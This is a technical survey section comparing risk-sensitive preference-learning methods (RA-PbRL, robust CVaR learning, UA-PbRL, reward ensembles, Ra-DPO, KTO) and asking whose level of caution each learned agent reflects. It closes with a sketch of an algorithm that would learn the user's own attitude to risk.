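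## Preference learning combined with a risk-sensitive objective

Several groups have trained cautious agents from ordinary comparisons, although these comparisons reveal little about a user's attitude towards risk. The researchers learn the reward from people and then optimise a risk measure that they choose themselves. To judge whether such an agent is risk-aligned, we need to know what the risk measure treats as random, who sets the level of caution, and whether a risk-seeking user would get a different agent from a cautious one.

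### RA-PbRL: caution about how a run turns out

Many risk-sensitive algorithms need a reward for every step, but a person who compares two complete runs reveals only which one she prefers. Different step rewards can explain her answers equally well. A run with a total reward of 11 may have earned it all in one step, or 5.5 in each of two steps. An objective that sums the square roots of the step rewards would score this run at 3.32 in the first case and 4.69 in the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a risk measure for preference-based learning to depend only on a run's total reward.

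They model this reward as a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, and the learner estimates the weights. A feature may describe the whole run, so the reward need not be a sum over steps. For example, a designer could include the square root of total earnings as a feature, which would let the reward equal Alice's utility. However, comparisons of finished runs would not show whether the weight belongs on that feature or on total earnings.

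The objectives that Zhao and colleagues allow are weighted averages of outcomes ranked from worst to best:

Φ(X) = ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dG(τ), with τ running from 0 to 1.

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the outcome at position τ in the ranking, and G(τ) is the share of the total weight that goes to the worst fraction τ of cases. For the expected value, G(τ) = τ, and for CVaR, G(τ) = τ/α until it reaches 1. Bob's squared weights correspond to G(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)². In the gamble between 11 and 0, this gives the worse half three quarters of the weight, so the gamble is worth 2.75 to him, as before. With G(τ) = τ², the better half gets three quarters, and the gamble is worth 8.25. The family therefore includes some risk-seeking attitudes. It excludes Carol's because Zhao and colleagues limit how steeply G can rise, and with her risk function √p, the slope of G grows without limit towards the best outcomes.

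The static version applies Φ once, to the distribution of trajectory rewards. The nested version works backwards from the end of the run:

- V(complete run) = r(complete run)
- V(history) = Φ(V(history, next action, next state))

All the reward arrives at the end of the run, so the value of a situation and the policy must both depend on everything that led to that situation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the reward is a sum of step rewards, both versions agree at the start of the run with the usual step-by-step definitions.

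Their algorithm, RA-PbRL, takes the risk level α as an input and repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from past runs, and keep every set of probabilities that is close enough to the estimate.
2. Fit the reward to past comparisons, and keep every reward function that fits about as well.
3. Keep each policy that could still be the best by the chosen risk objective, given some of the remaining probabilities and rewards.
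4. From these policies, run the two whose risk-adjusted values could differ most, and ask the user which of the two runs she prefers.

The algorithm is cautious about random outcomes but not about its uncertainty over what the user wants. If it doesn't know whether Alice wants the crate, it has a reason to bring the crate and find out. This makes sense for an agent that can keep asking questions, although the user bears the consequences of its experiments.

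Zhao and colleagues measure regret by how far the two policies fall short of the best value of the chosen objective, added up over K episodes. For the static version, they prove an upper bound that, apart from logarithmic factors, is proportional to

L × (S²A × H^1.5 + d) × √K,

where S, A, H and d are the numbers of states, actions, steps and features, and L is the steepest slope of G. The average regret per episode therefore falls to at most about a tenth when K grows a hundredfold. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so the bound at α = 0.05 is 20 times the bound for the average. The nested bound also depends on how rarely a policy reaches the least accessible state. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, one term of the bound is 100 times larger than if the agent always visited the state. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which this dependence is unavoidable.

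The first experiment tested RA-PbRL on a simulated problem with four states, three actions and six steps, using α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and 50 trials for each setting. Regret first grew in proportion to the number of episodes and then more slowly, as the theory predicts. The second experiment trained a simulated running robot, Half Cheetah, for 10 million time steps with 10,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the robot's total reward. It replaced the exact algorithm with a simpler one based on linear functions and gradient descent. The paper reports that regret was significantly lower in bad scenarios than for the other algorithms, including one that optimises the average. But every algorithm was scored by a CVaR chosen in advance, so the experiments show that RA-PbRL pursues a given attitude to risk well without showing that any user has that attitude.

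Choosing the right α would not be enough either, because the risk measure acts on a reward scale that the learner infers from inconsistent answers. For the two users discussed earlier, returns of 0, 5 and 11 scored 0, 2 and 3 for the first and 0, 1 and 3 for the second. With α = 0.8, the gamble scores 1.125 for both. The agent therefore takes the safe 5 for the first user and gambles for the second, although neither has said anything about risk.

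### When some of the answers are false

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, preprint, September 2026) extends this approach to corrupted feedback. After each run, the learner gets one comparison between that run and a fixed reference run. Ni and Lai assume that an adversary sees each answer and may reverse up to C of them. The learner then plans for static CVaR at a given α, adding the remaining target to the state.

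The learner limits the damage by giving less weight to answers about kinds of run that it knows little about, since one false answer could change its estimate most there. When the transition probabilities are known, the main terms of the regret bound are

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ measures how strongly answers respond to differences in reward. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of false answers. At α = 0.2, the first is 2.2 times as large as at α = 1, while the second is 5 times as large. CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad run by up to 1/α, so an error about bad runs matters more to a cautious agent.

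In simulations with 6,000 comparisons, 20 false answers and α = 0.2, the weighted method's total regret ended between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the type of attack. Without the weighting, it ended between 5,367 and 5,505. A third learner that ignored the possibility of tampering sometimes had lower regret than both, but with 80 false answers its confidence set excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials. For risk alignment, greater caution therefore requires more reliable feedback, even if α is exactly what the user would want. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also aims to make preference learning robust, using risk-sensitive games.

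### UA-PbRL: caution about what people want

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, use CVaR for a different reason. Their agent learns from a fixed collection of runs and comparisons, in which some runs appear in many comparisons and others in only a few. The usual Bradley-Terry fit gives each run a single score, with no indication that the score is more certain for a run that won 300 of 400 comparisons than for one that won 3 of 4.

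Their method, UA-PbRL, keeps this information in four stages:

1. For each run, it estimates the chance of beating an average run, as a Beta distribution. In the simplest version, each win adds 1 to one parameter of the distribution and each loss adds 1 to the other. If both start at 1, the standard deviation is 0.18 after 3 wins in 4 and 0.02 after 300 in 400.
2. A reward model learns to predict a mean and a standard deviation for every step, instead of a single reward.
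3. A second model learns the distribution of the total return, using rewards drawn from the reward model.
4. The agent picks actions to maximise the CVaR of that distribution at α = 0.1, while keeping track of past rewards.

The distribution in the third stage combines randomness in the environment with uncertainty about the reward. An agent that uses this distribution can't distinguish Alice's two errands, the parcels and the crate, and at α = 0.1 it assigns both a value of 0.

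Mixing the two can also understate the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The standard recursion for return distributions, which Xu and colleagues use, treats the reward at each step as an independent draw. A standard deviation of 0.08 per step is typical of the risky squares in their gridworld. Over 25 such steps, independent errors partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the agent has misunderstood its user in the same way at every step, the errors add up and the standard deviation is 2.

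Xu and colleagues tested the method in mazes where a short route crosses a region with random disturbances and a longer route avoids it. The table compares the method with ordinary preference-based learning in three continuous mazes. The last two columns show the average number of time steps the agent spent in the disturbed region.

| Maze | Worst-tenth reward, ordinary | Worst-tenth reward, UA-PbRL | Steps in region, ordinary | Steps in region, UA-PbRL |
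|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60.0 | −16.6 | 272.7 | 86.1 |
| 2 | 42.3 | 53.1 | 121.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 48.9 | 71.1 | 27.7 |

Average rewards were similar or slightly higher with UA-PbRL. The results varied widely between the four random seeds. In the first maze, the average reward of −16.6 had a standard deviation of 58.9.

Xu and colleagues generated the comparisons in these mazes themselves instead of collecting them from people. A run along the risky route beat a run along the safe one 60 percent of the time, and they counted it as a success when the agent took the safe route anyway. The agent would therefore take the safe route, though longer, even for a user who likes the short route and accepts its risks. It might also avoid a safe route if people had rarely compared runs along it, because it can't tell an unfamiliar route from a dangerous one.

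Xu and colleagues chose the risk level by trying several values in another task, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target:

| α | Average reward | Worst-tenth reward | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| 0.2 | −1,993 | −2,539 | 30.1 |
| 0.1 | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| 0.05 | −2,084 | −2,420 | 19.1 |

They chose 0.1 to balance reward against time in the risky region. A robot owner who cares only about average reward would choose 1, and one who mainly wants to keep the robot out of that region would choose 0.05.

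In a further experiment with simulated walking and running robots, Xu and colleagues used comparisons made by real people and added random penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. In one walking task, UA-PbRL earned 679 on average and 659 in the worst tenth of runs, against 449 and 223 for ordinary preference-based learning. The comparisons came from a public benchmark for the original tasks, which have no random penalties, so they apparently don't reflect people's views about this risk. Xu and colleagues write that their method avoids risky behaviours "even if they may be preferred".

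They also fine-tuned two small language models on comparisons that favour safe answers, and GPT-4o judged the results on 280 prompts. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned with UA-PbRL beat the original model 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for standard RLHF. Distributional preference learning, which models disagreement among people who judge by different criteria, scored 62.9 percent.

### Weighing several possible rewards

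A simpler way to be cautious about an inferred reward is to keep several reward functions that fit the data. For each policy, the agent computes the expected return under every function, then averages only the lowest values.

Suppose that five reward functions fit Alice's answers equally well. Three of them value the crate at 11 and two value it at 0, while all five give the parcels an expected return of 5.5. The crate is worth 6.6 on average, so a robot that is neutral to uncertainty about the reward brings it. A robot that evaluates each option by the worst 40 percent of the reward functions values the crate at 0, so its caution about the reward leads it to set out with the parcels, even though their return depends more on chance.

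How well this approach works depends on whether the candidate rewards disagree where data are sparse. Xu and colleagues tested an agent with five reward models and a risk-averse objective. In the second maze, it spent 98 steps in the disturbed region, compared with 121 for ordinary preference-based learning and 5 for UA-PbRL. They note that nobody has fully explained how disagreement between such models relates to uncertainty about human preferences.

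### Risk as drift from a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. It raises the probability of responses that people preferred, and lowers that of the ones they rejected, relative to a fixed reference model. If π is the model in training and π_ref the reference, the implied reward of response y to prompt x is

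β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

plus a term that is the same for all responses to that prompt. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) worry in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* that a model may lose reasoning ability if it drifts too far from the reference model. They measure drift at each position in a response by comparing the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 50 percent each, and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 percent. The logarithm of the ratio π_ref/π is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second. The average of these values, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is 0.51. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of drift.

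Their method, Ra-DPO, replaces this average with a risk measure Φ, either CVaR or the exponential objective, and adds up the results over the response:

D(x, y) = sum over positions of Φ(log[π_ref(z | x, earlier tokens) / π(z | x, earlier tokens)]).

The token z is a random draw from the reference model. If u is the difference between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, the modified Bradley-Terry model gives the preferred one a probability of

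σ(u − β[D(rejected) − D(preferred)]),

where σ is the logistic function. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A second version multiplies the new term by an adjustable weight and uses the preferred response's drift only as a fixed baseline.

The randomness here is in which token comes next, not in what happens to the user. If Bob asks whether to take the gamble, "gamble" and "take the 5" may be equally close to what the reference model would write, so nothing in Ra-DPO favours the advice that suits him. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, distinguishing the risk they treat from the way people perceive uncertain events. They also say their method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content. The designer sets the risk parameter, and the theory requires a concave risk measure, which Zhang and colleagues say implies risk aversion.

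In tests on film reviews and on dialogues with an assistant, Ra-DPO predicted people's choices about as well as an earlier token-level method, or better, with less drift. Zhang and colleagues also used the AlpacaEval benchmark, which compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. With a correction for response length, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7 percent of comparisons, against 44.7 percent for DPO and 52.2 to 53.0 percent for the earlier token-level method. Without the correction, all the methods scored between 51.1 and 53.5 percent, with margins of error of almost 2 points. The paper names two different baseline models for these figures, so the order of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

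Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues' KTO (2024) comes closer to human attitudes towards risk because it uses the value function of prospect theory. But it applies that function to the score of a response, not to the money or health that a user may gain or lose by following it. It also uses the same curve for everyone, so it may describe how people in general react to good and bad responses, but it doesn't measure whether a particular user is cautious. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, KTO had a win rate of 50.2 percent after correction for length.

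### Whose level of caution the agent follows

| Method | What is random | Who sets the risk level | Would a risk-seeking user get a different agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-PbRL (Zhao and colleagues) | How the run turns out | The designer | Only if the designer chose a risk-seeking G |
| Robust CVaR learning (Ni and Lai) | How the run turns out | The designer | No |
| UA-PbRL (Xu and colleagues) | The run and the learned reward | The designer | No |
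| Several candidate rewards | Which reward is right | The designer | No |
| Ra-DPO (Zhang and colleagues) | The next token | The designer | No |

The answers in the last column allow for one exception, which is that a risk-seeking user might give different comparisons and so change the learned reward. Even then, none of these methods would treat the difference as evidence of her attitude to risk. They are all risk-sensitive, but each is risk-aligned only with users who share the attitude its designer chose.

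A risk level such as α = 0.1 may match few users' preferences. For example, a gamble might pay 1,000 with a probability of 89 percent and nothing otherwise. The worst tenth of cases all pay nothing, so the agent values the gamble at 0 and would rather take a sure 1. Alice and Bob are both cautious, but each values the gamble as much as a sure 792. The agent's regret for either of them is therefore 791, while an agent that maximised the average would have correctly chosen the gamble for both.

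A fixed, cautious risk level is easier to defend when other people bear the risk. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks for ways to falsify passports. The model trained with standard RLHF offered suggestions, while the one trained with UA-PbRL declined. Even if the person asking is happy to take risks, that gives the model no reason to help. Zhao and colleagues make a related point about responses that harm only a minority of users. If one response causes a loss of 100 for 1 user in 100 and no loss for the others, while another causes a loss of 2 for everyone, the first has the lower average loss, 1 instead of 2. But among the worst-off 5 percent of users, the first response's average loss is 20, compared with 2 for the second. Here the risk level reflects how much weight the developer gives to the people who fare worst, not any one user's willingness to take risks.

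Buchak argues that a cautious default can also be right when the agent doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. Both defences still require a reason for the particular level of caution. A value that balances reward against time in a risky region for a simulated robot may not suit a chatbot or a savings account.

### What an algorithm that learns the level would add

RA-PbRL would need two changes to learn the attitude as well as the reward. Its fourth step already looks for two policies whose risk-adjusted values could differ widely, but the user sees only one run of each. She would instead have to compare the two lotteries. The algorithm would also need an adjustable attitude in its model of her answers, such as

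P(she prefers lottery A to B) = σ(Φₖ(A) − Φₖ(B)),

where k determines the weighting G. It could then estimate k together with the reward.

Suppose that users value each unit equally and weight a chance p as pᵏ. The probability at which a user starts to prefer a chance of 11 units to a sure 5 determines k. A risk-neutral user starts at 45 percent, which gives k = 1. Bob starts at 67 percent, which gives k = 2, and Carol at 21 percent, which gives k = 0.5. For k of 1 or more, the slope of G never exceeds k, so Zhao and colleagues' condition on G holds. For smaller k the condition fails, so their guarantee would cover Bob but not Carol. Alice also starts at 67 percent, so the algorithm would need to ask more questions to find out whether its formula fits the user.

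Tung and colleagues took a first step in this direction with a learner that estimated prospect-theory parameters from comparisons between lotteries, though only with simulated users. Such an algorithm would also have to act before it had determined k. It could keep every value that fits the answers so far and start by acting on the most cautious reasonable one. It would then ask about the lottery for which the remaining values give the most different results.

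A simple experiment would distinguish such an algorithm from existing ones. Bob and Carol would give it identical comparisons of finished runs, along with their own answers about a few lotteries. The agent it trains for each user would then choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11. Bob's agent should take the 5, and Carol's should gamble. An algorithm with a fixed risk level and only the comparisons of finished runs has no basis for treating the two users differently.
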